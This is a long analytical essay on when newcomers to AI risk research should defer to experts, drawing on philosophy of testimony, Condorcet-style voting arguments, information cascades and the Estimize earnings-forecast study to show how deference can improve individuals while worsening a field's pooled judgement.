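Dellsén told Wright that his comparison applies only once both groups have agreed. This doesn't fix the proof, because the last column of the table already covers only hypotheses that both experts accept, and a dependent pair can still do better or worse than the separate pair. Dellsén's paper also offers a weaker assumption, that the gap in dependence between the groups is larger than the gap in how often they agree on truths. But once the experts are matched, this assumption is algebraically equivalent to the conclusion and so cannot support it.

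The climate example still holds despite the objection. Someone who copies a leader accepts exactly what the leader accepts, true or false, so their two acceptances together are only as much evidence as one. Wright's criticism matters for experts who persuade each other with arguments, but it does little to help a newcomer who adopts a conclusion on trust.

Wright also thinks independence is valuable and explains its value by what he calls critical triangulation. Other things being equal, a group that examines a hypothesis from a larger number of relevant critical viewpoints is less likely to accept it in error. If Iris accepts a claim because Jill does, Iris doesn't use her training to look for problems with it, and an objection only she could have spotted goes unnoticed.

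This supports a weaker conclusion than Dellsén's. It implies that groups whose members defer more will agree on more falsehoods, but they may also agree on more truths, so their agreement is not necessarily worse evidence. Wright thinks the stronger conclusion follows if the extra viewpoints prevent more false agreement than true agreement, as he would expect of real experts. He acknowledges that his argument depends on a substantive claim about groups and that other mechanisms could work against it.

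Background also matters in critical triangulation. Ten identical experts who judge separately check the same evidence ten times. Wright would expect three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve to miss more problems with an employment policy than a team of one of them, an experimental economist and a quantitative sociologist. If he is right, newcomers to AI risk who have all read the same syllabus and learned from the same mentors will add little, however hard each thinks. A newcomer who spent ten years investigating industrial accidents might raise a useful objection in her first month.

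### Whether newcomers count as experts

Dellsén's argument applies only to people whom others consult as experts. He thinks laypeople should defer to climate scientists about the climate, and his argument depends on some laypeople doing so, since a reliable consensus would be pointless if nobody relied on it.

Newcomers to AI risk don't fit neatly on either side. Many would say they aren't experts, but they also answer surveys, advise people who arrive after them, and get counted when somebody says what "the field" thinks. Even the freshman who considered rolling a die published a post on career planning that other students could use as advice.

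Dellsén defines experts as people who are more reliable than average on a topic and are recognised as such. A newcomer can be recognised as an expert without being more reliable than average, and that recognition is enough to mislead people. Suppose 70 of 100 people in a survey of AI safety workers expect human-level AI by some date, and 40 of those 70 are newcomers who took the date from the same three forecasters. A reader who counts 70 separate judgements makes the same mistake as in Dellsén's example of a copied climate consensus. The newcomers could prevent this by judging for themselves, but also by saying that they had deferred or by leaving the question blank.

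The duty to others is sometimes only a duty not to pass off a borrowed view as one's own. Whether newcomers should also form their own view depends on whether it would be worth anything to other people. Matheson doubts that it would. He argues that if experts agree about climate change, one more novice looking into it will hardly improve what society knows. Like Huemer, he also doubts that a novice can settle a question that divides the experts. But he thinks that people become better thinkers with practice and that their community benefits from having them. He adds that a novice can defer to experts about the answer while thinking through the reasons. In a footnote he observes that expertise comes in degrees, but he sets this aside for simplicity. A discussion of newcomers to AI risk has to account for these degrees, because someone who has spent eighteen months on one kind of safety test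 may know more about it than a famous researcher who has never run one.

The philosopher Allan Hazlett argues in *The Social Value of Non-Deferential Belief* (2016) that people who insist on judging for themselves have a habit of some value to society, even though they can look selfish or egotistical. His draft paper *Preferring Non-Testimonial Belief is a Social Virtue* uses the example of a group of hostages whom a villain will release only if they correctly answer a hard true-or-false question in arithmetic. They could draw straws and let one person answer, or they could each work alone, compare answers, and repeat this until everyone agrees.

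Suppose three hostages must solve a mathematics problem to be released, and each has an independent 80% chance of being right on every attempt. If one leader answers for all of them, they have an 80% chance of release. If they each work alone, trying again until all three agree, the chance rises above 98%. If one of them, Elinor, copies her neighbour's answers instead, it falls to 94%. Her answers are still as likely to be right as her neighbour's, but she has let the others down by roughly quadrupling the risk that everybody stays captive.

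In this example, a newcomer's honest work helps the others only if she is right more than half the time. If Elinor were right only 60% of the time, her work would still raise the chance of release from 94% to 96%, though it would take about one extra round on average. If she were right only 40% of the time, it would lower the chance to 91%, and the others would be better off if she copied. Hazlett accordingly limits his argument about reliability to competent people, and suggests that anyone else should rely on someone competent or abstain.

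On many questions, a newcomer to AI risk can't tell whether she is more likely to be right than wrong. She may well do better than chance at judging whether an experiment supports the conclusion drawn from it. She has less reason to think she would do so on whether AI will automate most research by 2035, because a mistaken intuition that she shares with everyone else could make her more likely to be wrong than right. The case for independent judgement is therefore stronger for narrow questions she has studied than for the large questions common in surveys.

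Hazlett's argument draws on Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of competent, independent voters grows. In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) argues that no single notion of probability justifies assuming both competence and independence. The theorem's conclusion of near-certainty is therefore doubtful, but the hostages' smaller gain requires only that their errors be partly independent.

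Hazlett also explains how newcomers can use experts without copying them. One person might ask a biologist friend whether whales evolved from land mammals and accept the answer, while another asks the friend to go through the anatomical evidence. Both rely on the biologist, but the second has evidence she can assess for herself. A newcomer to AI risk can likewise ask a safety researcher for the results and the reasoning before asking for a conclusion.

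Even a good independent judgement doesn't help other people if they ignore it. The philosopher Tanesini argues that intellectual autonomy matters for knowledge because it allows a person to serve as an informant, and that others must recognise her as someone who can answer for her beliefs. If senior researchers never read what newcomers write, newcomers who think independently bear the burden of doing so without benefiting the field.

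### The dangers that AI risk researchers describe

People who work on AI risk have their own version of the argument. *Dangers of deference*, a September 2022 post by TsviBT, briefly lists ways that deferring goes wrong. Later posts link to it, including one from 2025 with advice for researchers on the core problems of AI alignment.

One danger is double-counting. Suppose a researcher finds evidence that favours a claim by 4 to 1, and three colleagues adopt her view. Someone who starts at even odds and treats the four opinions as separate evidence will multiply the odds by 4 for each opinion and reach 256 to 1, when the correct odds are still 4 to 1. This is a small-scale example of Dellsén's copied consensus.

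Another danger is that people with the same borrowed beliefs do the same things, so many options worth exploring go untried. People who defer also look for less information, because a newcomer who will adopt her mentor's view whatever she finds has little reason to seek out new results. Dellsén's proof leaves out this loss because it assumes that both groups have the same evidence, when a field whose newcomers defer may gather less of it.

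TsviBT also worries that an organisation's leaders may, as public relations, express more confidence in a plan than they feel, and that followers who can't see the difference may sincerely adopt that confidence. When people allocate money based on opinions they took from others, they create openings for hype, fraud and power grabs. These problems get worse if people trust whoever others already trust, because each new follower attracts more.

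The post describes mechanisms but gives no measurements, so we can't learn from it which dangers are large. TsviBT recommends giving substantial weight to what one can see for oneself, but doesn't tell people to stop listening to others. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, written in November 2025, TsviBT accepts that people must defer on most important questions, but adds another danger, that widespread deference makes an open question look settled.

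One commenter on *Dangers of deference* thought the right amount of deference depends on the role a person wants. Someone who hopes to make discoveries should be especially wary of deferring on the topics she plans to specialise in, because early deference can become a habit and hide a flaw in the field's whole approach. She should defer about what is worth investigating but judge for herself what is true. When somebody she trusts is confident of a surprising claim, she should examine what they examined and reach her own conclusion. TsviBT agreed that it was better to defer about what to investigate than about what is true.

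Another commenter preferred the term "delegating" beliefs, because delegating is a deliberate choice of whom to trust and about what. The commenter accepted that delegating has drawbacks but thought it saves an enormous amount of effort and probably makes people more accurate, provided they delegate to mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. This is a good reply to the dangers to the person who defers, but it does not address double-counting, which misleads other people even when every delegated belief is sensible. Choosing mainstream thinkers can also mean choosing the people everyone else already defers to, a habit TsviBT expects to make the other dangers worse.

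## The case for keeping one's own view while acting on the shared one

A newcomer can defer to experts when deciding what to do and still tell other people what she would have concluded on her own. If she does both, her decisions lose no accuracy, and others in the field still learn what she noticed.

Michael Aird, posting as MichaelA (2021), described this practice in *Independent impressions*. He keeps track of his independent impression separately from his all-things-considered view, and makes clear which one he is reporting. He tries to feel comfortable reporting the impression even when better-informed people disagree, but bases his decisions on the all-things-considered view. For example, his impression was that a dystopia from which humanity could never recover might well be more likely than extinction and deserved more attention. Few people who had thought hard about such risks seemed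 to agree, so he moved his all-things-considered view some way towards theirs and chose his work based on that. He still sometimes reported his impression, because he feared that his communities would otherwise become too certain and too uniform.

Even a newcomer who has learned all she knows about AI from other people's arguments can have an independent impression, as long as she has judged those arguments for herself.

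Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, applied a similar habit to the steps of an argument. Mathematicians who check proofs by computer can type "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved yet, and the software accepts it for now and checks the rest. Shlegeris wanted people to know where the sorrys are in their case for working on AI safety. Someone who writes "because Nick Bostrom says so" beside one step can still believe the conclusion and act on it, but she now knows what sort of news should change her mind.

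The argument that first convinced Shlegeris was roughly that superintelligence would be a big deal and nobody knew what goal to give it, so it might be worth finding out. This skipped over whether AI would become powerful gradually, whether some other drastic technology would arrive first, and whether anybody could do useful work before knowing how the systems would be built. He thought all three questions had good answers, and ten years later he still accepted the conclusion, but he regretted mistaking a sketch for a full argument. He wanted newcomers to be able to say that a step puzzles them without seeming to reject the conclusion, which would also show experts where their argument is weak.

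### What a bare conclusion leaves out

Two people who reason perfectly can still mislead each other if they report only their final beliefs. The earlier example of the woman and her friend comes from Emrik's comment on *Deference Culture in EA* (Joey, 2022). They both started at odds of 1 to 6, which her evidence multiplied by 12 and her friend's multiplied by 3. Both should therefore end at odds of 6 to 1, or about 86%, but averaging their probabilities would give 50%.

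The woman can work this out only because she knows where her friend started and that the friend has not yet adjusted to anyone else. Suppose instead that the friend has already heard from her, has correctly moved to 6 to 1, and reports that. A third person who starts at 1 to 6 and treats the two reports as independent impressions will multiply by 12 and then by 36, reaching 72 to 1. The friend was right to act on the all-things-considered view, but reporting it misled the third person because it already included the woman's evidence.

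Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk had made the same point with a coin in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*. Jane and James both think there is a 20% chance that a coin is biased, in which case it lands heads 75% of the time. Each flips it five times. Jane gets five heads and becomes 65% confident that the coin is biased, while James gets four heads and a tail and becomes 39% confident. Together, their results should make them 83% confident. They can reach that figure without describing every flip if Jane says that her results are about 7.6 times as likely with a biased coin as with a fair one, and James says that his are about 2.5 times as likely.

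Salamon and Rayhawk warn that the evidence has to be independent. If three of James's heads were flips of Jane's that he had watched, he added only one head and one tail of his own, and the correct joint figure is 59%, which is lower than Jane's. Newcomers to AI risk who have read the same handful of reports are in James's position, so they need to say what their evidence was as well as how far it moved them.

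### Saying whom one defers to

Many newcomers have no independent impression of the large questions. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) suspected that this was true of most people who quoted dates for powerful AI. He feared that people were treating one another's dates as independent impressions when all the dates relied on the knowledge of perhaps ten people. He asked people to say whom they were deferring to and how, and to ask the same of anyone whose date they requested. In one of his example answers, the speaker put her own numbers into a published forecasting model after half an hour's thought, got 2030, and doesn't know whether she accepts the model's assumptions. In another, the speaker has no view and doesn't know whom to trust. Clarke also started a survey on whom people defer to.

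A commenter under his post wrote that in 2018, more than a dozen people had told them AI was about to reach a certain capability. When the commenter asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter traced the belief to Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right, so deferring to him had served these people well. But a listener who counted their claims as a dozen separate judgements would have greatly overestimated the strength of the evidence.

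TsviBT (2025), in *The problem of graceful deference*, goes further than Clarke. TsviBT argues that many people in the field made the same strategic mistake together, and that they could have avoided it without deferring any less, simply by saying that they were deferring. If people say they believe something mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky does, a critic can examine Yudkowsky's argument and check whether he believes it at all. But when they present the belief as their own, the critic has to argue with what TsviBT calls "an amorphous unaccountable ooze".

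This claims too much for labels. Listeners can use them to see how many separate judgements have been made, but labelling doesn't add a judgement. If a hundred people openly defer to one strategist who has overlooked something, an outsider will know that she is hearing one opinion, but the oversight will remain until somebody examines it. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, objected in the comments that people who planned to spend their careers on AI risk could have studied the strategic questions for themselves. He thought some of Yudkowsky's mistakes had been obvious at the time. TsviBT replied that each of those questions could take a career to master, and reported having told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. The post was about limiting the harm from whatever deference remained. That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't answer Wei Dai's objection,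 because somebody still has to do the checking that labels make possible.

Labels can also make a group look better than it is. In the discussion under Joey's post, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that effective altruists might defer no more than law students or graduate students, and only be more open about it. Another participant answered that being open about deference does more to impress outsiders than to make anyone's beliefs correct.

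TsviBT's follow-up, *Tools for deferring gracefully*, suggests that a newcomer challenged on a borrowed claim can name its source and invite the challenger to debate that person. She should also be able to say what would make her stop trusting the source, such as visible errors or a history of plausible arguments that later failed. This gives her a reason to change her mind even if the expert doesn't, which partly fixes a weakness of copied beliefs. She can also make clear which judgements are her own. If she says that every expert whose writing makes sense to her thinks alignment is hard, but that she hasn't tried it herself, listeners can tell that her only independent judgement was about which writing made sense.

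TsviBT also suggests arguing from a weaker claim that one can judge without help. The student who compared rushing into research with staying at university needed to know only that the chance of early arrival was below about 91%, and could see that without adopting anyone else's predicted date.

Finally, anyone who adjusts a probability towards other people's should publish the unadjusted one too. Ryan Greenblatt comes close to doing this in his comment on Ord's *Broad timelines*, where he gave less deferential figures to avoid cascades. But those figures are only "somewhat" closer to his own view, so readers can't tell how much they still reflect other people's opinions. It would be more useful to give readers both his unadjusted probability and the adjusted one than a single figure in between.

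### Voting for an answer one thinks is wrong

The practice asks people to put forward conclusions they may think are probably false. Academic philosophers face the same difficulty, because equally able colleagues reject almost every view they defend. In *Philosophy Without Belief*, Zach Barnett (2019) argues that philosophers seem irrational if they keep believing their controversial views, and insincere if they defend those views without believing them. He recommends that they set aside other people's agreement and disagreement while they think a question through, and hold whatever view then seems right. For example, a philosopher named Pat finds the arguments for physicalism convincing. If her colleagues move towards dualism for reasons that don't convince her, she may come to think dualism is more likely to be true, but she can remain a physicalist in her work.

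Barnett considers a more cautious alternative from Sanford Goldberg, in which having a view means thinking it more likely than not while admitting that the evidence doesn't justify believing it. This works badly when there are more than two options. If three theories of ethics are equally popular, someone who respects her colleagues should give each a probability of about a third, and then nobody can have a view. The problem would be even worse for a newcomer choosing among ten research directions.

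His later paper, *Six Roles for Inclination* (2024), shows why a group might want its members to behave like Pat. Five people on a logic team vote on which of two answers is correct, and the team scores if the majority is right. Ash works out her answer, then peeks at the paper of Violet, the best player, and sees the other answer. Ash should think Violet is probably right. But her vote matters only if the other four are split two against two. In that case, counting Ash, three of the five players reached her answer, which may outweigh Violet's skill. If Violet is right 90% of the time, the others are each right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, the team is right about 93% of the time when everybody votes for her own answer and 90% of the time when everybody copies Violet.

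On these figures, it makes no difference if Ash alone copies Violet. In the only split where Ash's vote counts, the two answers are equally likely to be right, so the team stays at 92.8%. If a second player also copies, Violet's answer always has a majority and the score falls to 90%. If Violet were right only 85% of the time, the first copier would lower the team's score from 91.8% to 90%, and the second would lower it to 85%. The damage therefore depends on how many people defer, and a newcomer who considers only her own case may see no harm in deferring. Barnett also accepts that Ash should copy if the gap in ability is large enough, say 99% against 60%.

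Barnett calls Ash's attitude to her own answer an inclination, a judgement based only on her assessment of the problem and not on what her teammates think. He distinguishes this from a belief about which answer the problem supports. A logic problem always supports its correct answer, so if Ash trusts Violet, she should believe that it supports Violet's. An inclination is also different from what Ash would have thought on her own, since she might be the sort of person who panics and writes nothing without teammates there. Barnett compares her to a juror whom the judge has told to disregard a video that the police obtained without a warrant. The juror believes what the video shows but can still consider where the rest of the evidence points.

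In *Rational Endorsement*, Will Fleisher (2018) describes a related attitude. Inquiry benefits from researchers who are committed advocates of their own theories, but widespread disagreement makes it hard to explain this commitment as belief. Fleisher calls it endorsement and thinks it has its own standards of rationality. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, he responds to the charge of insincerity by arguing that endorsing a theory deceives nobody. That is true among people who understand the convention, but a journalist who hears a newcomer put the chance of catastrophe at 40% will take the figure as the newcomer's considered belief. Outside a seminar, newcomers therefore need to say whether they are stating a belief or an endorsement.

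### Which view should guide the work

Fleisher's researcher spends her working life on the theory she endorses, whereas Aird chooses his research by his all-things-considered view. As soon as Aird published his post, a commenter called xccf argued that people should follow their own impressions in research and careers too, because the spread of work would then roughly match the community's combined judgement. Suppose that 60 of 100 people favour one approach, 30 another and 10 a third. Every approach gets some work if they all follow their own impressions, but all 100 may end up on the most popular one if they pool their views first and each act on the result.

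Aird agreed that this could happen but didn't think it had to, since a community that keeps track of its uncertainty can spread its people on purpose. He added that people have different strengths. If Alice thinks one problem matters most but is much better suited to the problem that Bob thinks matters most, and they trust each other's judgement, they may do best to swap problems. He also didn't think everyone could have a well-informed impression of every question that bears on a career. xccf answered that spreading people on purpose requires somebody who can see where everyone already works, and suggested treating a job offer as a sign that such a person wants more people in that area. But that sign depends on the employer's judgement, and if funders and employers all defer to the same few experts, their offers will favour the same approach.

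Aird also accepted xccf's argument that people know their own impressions in much more detail than the views they borrow, so somebody who acts on a borrowed view can misapply it. She might finish a project, describe it to the expert whose opinion led her to it, and learn that, on the expert's actual view, it was never going to help.

A newcomer can also easily combine the two views wrongly. Suppose she thinks a neglected project has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good, the experts give it a 10% chance of doing 10 units, and she weights the two views equally. If she averages the chances and the benefits separately, she gets a 35% chance of 55 units, which is worth about 19. But the project is worth 60 if she is right and 1 if the experts are, so its expected value is 30.5. Averaging separately gives too low a value because the project is most likely to succeed in the same case where success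 is most valuable. If an established project offers 25 units, this error would lead her to choose it over the neglected one, which is worth more. She can avoid the error by working out the neglected project's expected value under each view before she averages.

### Whether people can keep the two views apart

All of this assumes that someone who has heard the expert's answer can still report what she would have concluded without it. Research on anchoring, the pull of a number on later estimates, gives some reason to doubt this. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel in front of people, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number where it stopped, and what they thought the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those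 who had seen it stop at 65. An expert's date for human-level AI is probably even harder to set aside because, unlike the wheel, it is informative, though the experiment didn't test whether people can set a number aside when they try.

People who have tried the practice report that it is difficult. Emrik told Aird that it is hard to keep the two kinds of belief separate for long, and that other people's opinions almost certainly influence the supposedly independent one. Abhinand Shibu, who read the post three years later, liked the theory but suspected that the views would influence each other. Greenblatt had the same difficulty. These are impressions of their own thinking, and none of the three measured the size of the effect.

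A listener could correct for an expert's influence on a newcomer if the listener knew its size. Suppose a newcomer would have guessed 2045 from the evidence alone, but has heard an expert say 2033 and sincerely reports an impression of 2039. A listener who knew that the expert's date had pulled her estimate halfway could work back to 2045. But even the newcomer doesn't know how far her estimate has moved. If fifty newcomers have heard the same expert, their reports will all lean the same way, and everyone will believe the reports are independent.

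Experts can also influence newcomers through their arguments. One commenter on Clarke's post warned that when somebody gives technical reasons why AI is so many years away, you may think you are responding to the reasons when you are really using them as an excuse to defer. The arguments may also be one-sided, because a person who holds a view may not mention the points against it. Clarke's side of the discussion maintained that accepting an argument because it persuades you isn't deference. That is right as a definition, but newcomers who each judge honestly from the same one-sided selection of arguments will still make the same mistakes.

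According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression* entry, Salamon and Rayhawk proposed in 2009 that people separate impressions based on evidence they had verified themselves from beliefs that also drew on other people's impressions. The boundary between the two was unclear from the start. The economist Robin Hanson thought the distinction valuable, but asked how to classify something he had recently looked up in an encyclopaedia, compared with something another person vaguely remembered looking up long ago.

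Keeping one's own view separate from an expert's is probably easiest on questions with many steps that a person can check. Ash can build a truth table after seeing Violet's answer, and the table will come out the same whatever Violet wrote. A forecast of when AI will automate research has few steps like that, and a newcomer who knows the expert's date can make choices along the way that lead back to it. She can guard against this by writing down her own answer before she sees the expert's. This is hardly possible for the field's famous questions, because she will probably hear the standard answers in her first week, but she can do it for a new experiment by reading the methods and predicting the result before she reads the conclusion.

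Emrik suggested that people whose main value to the community lies in the opinions they share should attend mostly to evidence they understand for themselves and partly ignore what others believe. Their beliefs would become a worse guide to their own decisions, but the opinions they shared would be more useful to others. This approach accepts the loss of individual accuracy that keeping two views was supposed to avoid.

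### The cost of an impression that one does not act on

Joey describes a woman, Sally, who has spent several hundred hours reading about effective altruism and works at one of its organisations. She knows of some unusual projects that most donors haven't heard of, and she spends several dozen hours investigating a couple of them. Then she thinks that professional grantmakers have more experience and probably more information, so she divides her donation evenly among their funds. Joey considers this a loss. He thinks people should defer less as they learn more, and that Sally could have done far more good by backing the best project she found.

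Someone who keeps two views would tell Sally to send her findings to the grantmakers before giving them the money. They could then weigh her evidence against everything else they know, and her hours would not have been wasted. But if they don't read what she sends, she will have spent all the time an independent judgement takes and ended up in the same position as someone who deferred from the start.

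With the invented variances used earlier, a newcomer's gain is similarly small, since even the best use of her own estimate made her only slightly more accurate than the expert she could have copied without studying. Most of the benefit from weeks of study therefore has to come from what other people do with her report, or from the skill she gains by practising. Shlegeris thought the practice essential, because people who only ever defer don't learn to do the thinking a field needs from its full-time researchers. But if she never acts on her own impression, she gets little feedback on it, because she doesn't find out what would have happened if she had.

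It may not be worth any one person's time to investigate a question just to stop deferring on it, even when the group would gain if one member did. TsviBT lists this as an unsolved problem. TsviBT has mentored many newcomers and watched them go round workshops asking established researchers what mattered and what they should work on. TsviBT tried to make them see that they were adopting a consensus to defer to, but never worked out how.

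## When deference makes a field's pooled judgement worse

Suppose four people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Their answers are 60, 90, 110 and 160. The mean is 105, so the group is off by only 5, although each member is off by at least 10. Now suppose the other three defer to the person who said 110 and move 80% of the way towards that answer. The estimates become 100, 106, 110 and 120. Three of the four are now closer to the truth, and the fourth is unchanged. But the mean has risen to 109, so the pooled judgement is off by 9.

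An identity explains how this can happen:

mean individual squared error = squared error of the group's mean + opinion diversity,

where opinion diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. For the proof, call a person's estimate *x*, the group's mean *m* and the truth *T*, and write *x* − *T* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *T*). Squaring this and averaging over the group leaves the average of (*x* − *m*)² plus (*m* − *T*)², because the cross term contains the average of *x* − *m*, which is zero.

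The table applies the identity to the four people and to two other things they could have done.

| What everybody does | Mean individual squared error | Squared error of the mean | Opinion diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps their own estimate | 1350 | 25 | 1325 |
| Moves 80% towards 110 | 134 | 81 | 53 |
| Moves 80% towards the group's mean, 105 | 78 | 25 | 53 |
| Moves 80% towards an outside expert's 102 | 60 | 7 | 53 |

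When they follow the person whose estimate is 110, the average individual error falls tenfold, but the group's error more than triples. The individual average improves because diversity falls by 1272, far more than the 56 by which the group's error rises.

The person at 110 was as accurate as anyone in the group, but less accurate than the mean of all four. Following somebody more accurate than the mean, such as the outside expert, always improves the mean, but following somebody who is only more accurate than most members can make it worse. If these four move 80% of the way towards the answer they follow, their mean improves only if that answer is between 92.5 and 105.

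Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, warn against reading the identity as a reason to seek diversity for its own sake, because a change that raises diversity usually changes individual errors too. Disagreement helps only when the errors cancel. If a fifth person joins the original four and guesses 300, diversity rises from 1325 to 7144, but the squared error of the mean also rises, from 25 to 1936.

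### Errors that averaging cannot remove

The result for the four people depends on where they happened to start. To see what deference does over many questions, suppose that *n* people make estimates that lean neither high nor low on average. Each has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their total error is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the mean:

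σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

As the group grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays at ρσ². The newcomers in the earlier arithmetic have an error variance of 9. If their errors are independent, the mean of ten newcomers has a variance of 0.9, and the mean of a thousand has 0.009. If their errors have a correlation of 1/3, the variance is 3.6 for ten newcomers and 3.006 for a thousand. It never falls below 3, the same variance as the mean of three independent newcomers. Each person's error can be thought of as a part that everybody shares plus a part of her own, and averaging cancels only the individual parts.

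The same formula shows how accurate the pool is when each newcomer defers enough to make their own answer as accurate as possible. An expert has an error variance of 1, and a newcomer whose errors are independent of the expert's does best by giving the expert's answer 90% of the weight. Suppose a hundred newcomers all do this and we average their answers.

| What each newcomer reports | Error variance of one newcomer | Error variance of the mean of 100 |
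|---|---|---|
| Her own estimate, errors independent of other newcomers' | 9 | 0.09 |
| 90% expert, 10% her own, same errors | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Her own estimate, errors with a correlation of 1/3 | 9 | 3.06 |
| 90% expert, 10% her own, same errors | 0.9 | 0.84 |

In the first two rows, deference makes each newcomer ten times more accurate but the pool nine times less accurate, because everyone shares most of the expert's error. In the last two rows, deference improves both, because the newcomers would have made similar mistakes anyway and the expert's error is smaller. On these figures, a correlation of only about 0.08 between the newcomers' errors is enough for deference to start helping the pool.

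This is a serious problem for the view that independent newcomers automatically improve a field's judgement. But the table assumes a plain average of the answers. Someone who had the expert's estimate and the newcomers' unadjusted ones could weight them properly. With a correlation of 1/3, the best weighting has a variance of about 0.75, compared with 0.84 when the newcomers have already deferred. A well-informed funder therefore gains from hearing what newcomers think before they adjust, even when the newcomers are poor judges.

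People can have correlated errors without copying anyone. Nobre and Fontanari asked 139 science and engineering students in São Paulo to guess independently how many pages a book had. The mean guess was 561, but the book had 784. When 105 students guessed how many sweets were in a jar, their mean was 531, but there were 636. One randomly chosen guess was more likely to be within 5% of the truth than the mean of 20 or more, because the means of larger groups cluster more closely around the same wrong number. The students did much better on the length of a paper strip, with a mean of 22.0 centimetres against a true length of 22.4. Nobre and Fontanari suspect that crowds have a reputation for accuracy partly because people remember the successes.

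Reading the same things can have a similar effect. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (Atwell and Twyman, 2023) describes a university admissions committee whose members all rely on test scores. Each member may judge applicants better than with no information, but the committee loses the information in transcripts and letters. In the paper's experiments, 947 people forecast US inflation and 1,198 estimated the number of sweets in a bowl. Crowds were more accurate when people chose their own aids to judgement than when Atwell and Twyman assigned the same aids at random. The benefit came from people making different errors with different aids, not from everybody finding the best one.

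Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that majority votes have a similar error floor, which adding voters cannot remove, if a shared cause of error can make voters more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time on nine questions out of ten, but a popular, misleading article cuts this to 40% on the tenth. A very large electorate will get the nine questions right and the tenth wrong, so its accuracy stays near 90% however many people vote. If the article cut each voter's accuracy only to 55%, a large enough electorate would still get the tenth question right.

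### Information cascades

People enter a field one after another and can see what earlier arrivals chose. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that an information cascade can start in this situation even when everybody behaves sensibly.

Suppose newcomers choose in turn between two research directions, A and B, each equally likely at the outset to be the better one. Every newcomer investigates privately and gets a signal that is right two times in three. She can see the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she follows her own signal.

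The first newcomer follows her signal. The second also follows his own, because if the two signals disagree, they cancel out. The third newcomer can therefore work out both signals from the first two choices. If both people chose A, she chooses A whatever her own signal, because one signal for B cannot outweigh two for A. The fourth newcomer can't infer her signal from that choice, so he is in the same position as she was, and he and everyone after him choose A too. If the first two people chose differently, their signals cancel out and the third newcomer follows her own signal, as the first did.

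In each pair of newcomers, both signals are right with probability 4/9, both are wrong with probability 1/9, and they split with probability 4/9. A cascade is therefore four times as likely to be right as wrong, and late arrivals who copy it are right 80% of the time. Alone, they would be right 67% of the time, so each of them is wise to copy. But a majority of 101 people who chose independently would be right more than 99.9% of the time. There is a 98% chance that a cascade has started after ten newcomers, and once it has, even hundreds more people joining the field would not make its choice more reliable.

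An outsider who sees a thousand newcomers choose A in a row has learned only the first two signals, and should be 80% confident in A. For the same reason, one well-informed person can rationally choose B. If her own evidence points to B and is right 90% of the time, it favours B by 9 to 1, which outweighs the 4 to 1 odds for A from everybody else's choices.

Cascades form because newcomers see which of two options earlier people chose, but not the evidence behind those choices. If newcomers also published their evidence, the hundredth could use that of the 99 before her as well as her own. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggested another remedy, which is to let the first several people choose before anyone sees the choices.

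### Forecasts of company earnings

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, measured how much harm copying does in practice, which models of cascades don't establish. They studied 2,516 users of Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast companies' earnings per share for the coming quarter. About a third were financial analysts. The rest included students and people who worked in the industries concerned, some of whom may have known things that Wall Street didn't. Users could open a page showing everybody else's forecasts and the current average, called the consensus, and Da and Huang could tell from the site's logs who had opened it.

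Da and Huang examined 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements between March 2012 and March 2015. Users who had looked at the page showing other users' forecasts gave less weight to their own information and were individually more accurate, by up to 0.7 cents a share. But the consensus was less accurate when more people had looked. Da and Huang estimate that it would miss by 3.8 cents more if everyone looked than if nobody did, which is a large difference given that the median miss was 3 cents.

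They used the error identity to find out why. For each announcement, they compared the forecasts of people who had looked with those of people who hadn't. The people who had looked made smaller individual errors on 54% of announcements, but their forecasts were less diverse on 59%, and their mean forecast was less accurate, also on 59%. This comparison somewhat favours the people who hadn't looked, because they made about 64% of the forecasts on a typical announcement and a mean of more forecasts tends to be more accurate.

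The people who looked may also have been the ones who knew least. To rule this out, Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. They randomly selected companies and users, and hid other users' forecasts from the selected users until they had entered their own, though they could still see the Wall Street consensus. Da and Huang paired each of these blind forecasts with one made at about the same time by a user who could see everything, and kept the 103 announcements that had at least 15 pairs. The blind forecasts were about a quarter of a cent less accurate individually, but their mean was more accurate than the mean of the other forecasts for 62 of the 103 announcements.

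Da and Huang put the probability of such a result arising by chance below 1 in 10,000, but the count alone doesn't support so small a figure. If the two methods were equally good and the announcements were independent, the blind consensus would have about a 2% chance of winning at least 62 times. That is still reasonable evidence that the blind consensus was better, but the experiment would be worth repeating.

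In a pilot with 13 of these companies, users who had entered a blind forecast could then see the other forecasts and revise their own, so Da and Huang could compare the same people before and after they looked. The blind consensus was more accurate than the revised one for ten companies, less accurate for two and tied for one. Individual blind forecasts were less accurate than revised ones for ten companies and more diverse for 12. As with the four people at the start, seeing other forecasts usually made individuals more accurate but made their consensus less accurate.

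The margins in the pilot were often tiny. One of the blind consensus's ten wins was Apple, where it missed by 7.44 cents and the revised consensus missed by 7.45. One of its two losses was the drug company Gilead, where the revised consensus was closer by 2.9 cents. The ten wins add up to 3.2 cents, and so do the two losses. The pilot therefore suggests that seeing other people's forecasts usually makes a consensus slightly worse, but it gives no reason to think that blind forecasting reduces the average miss.

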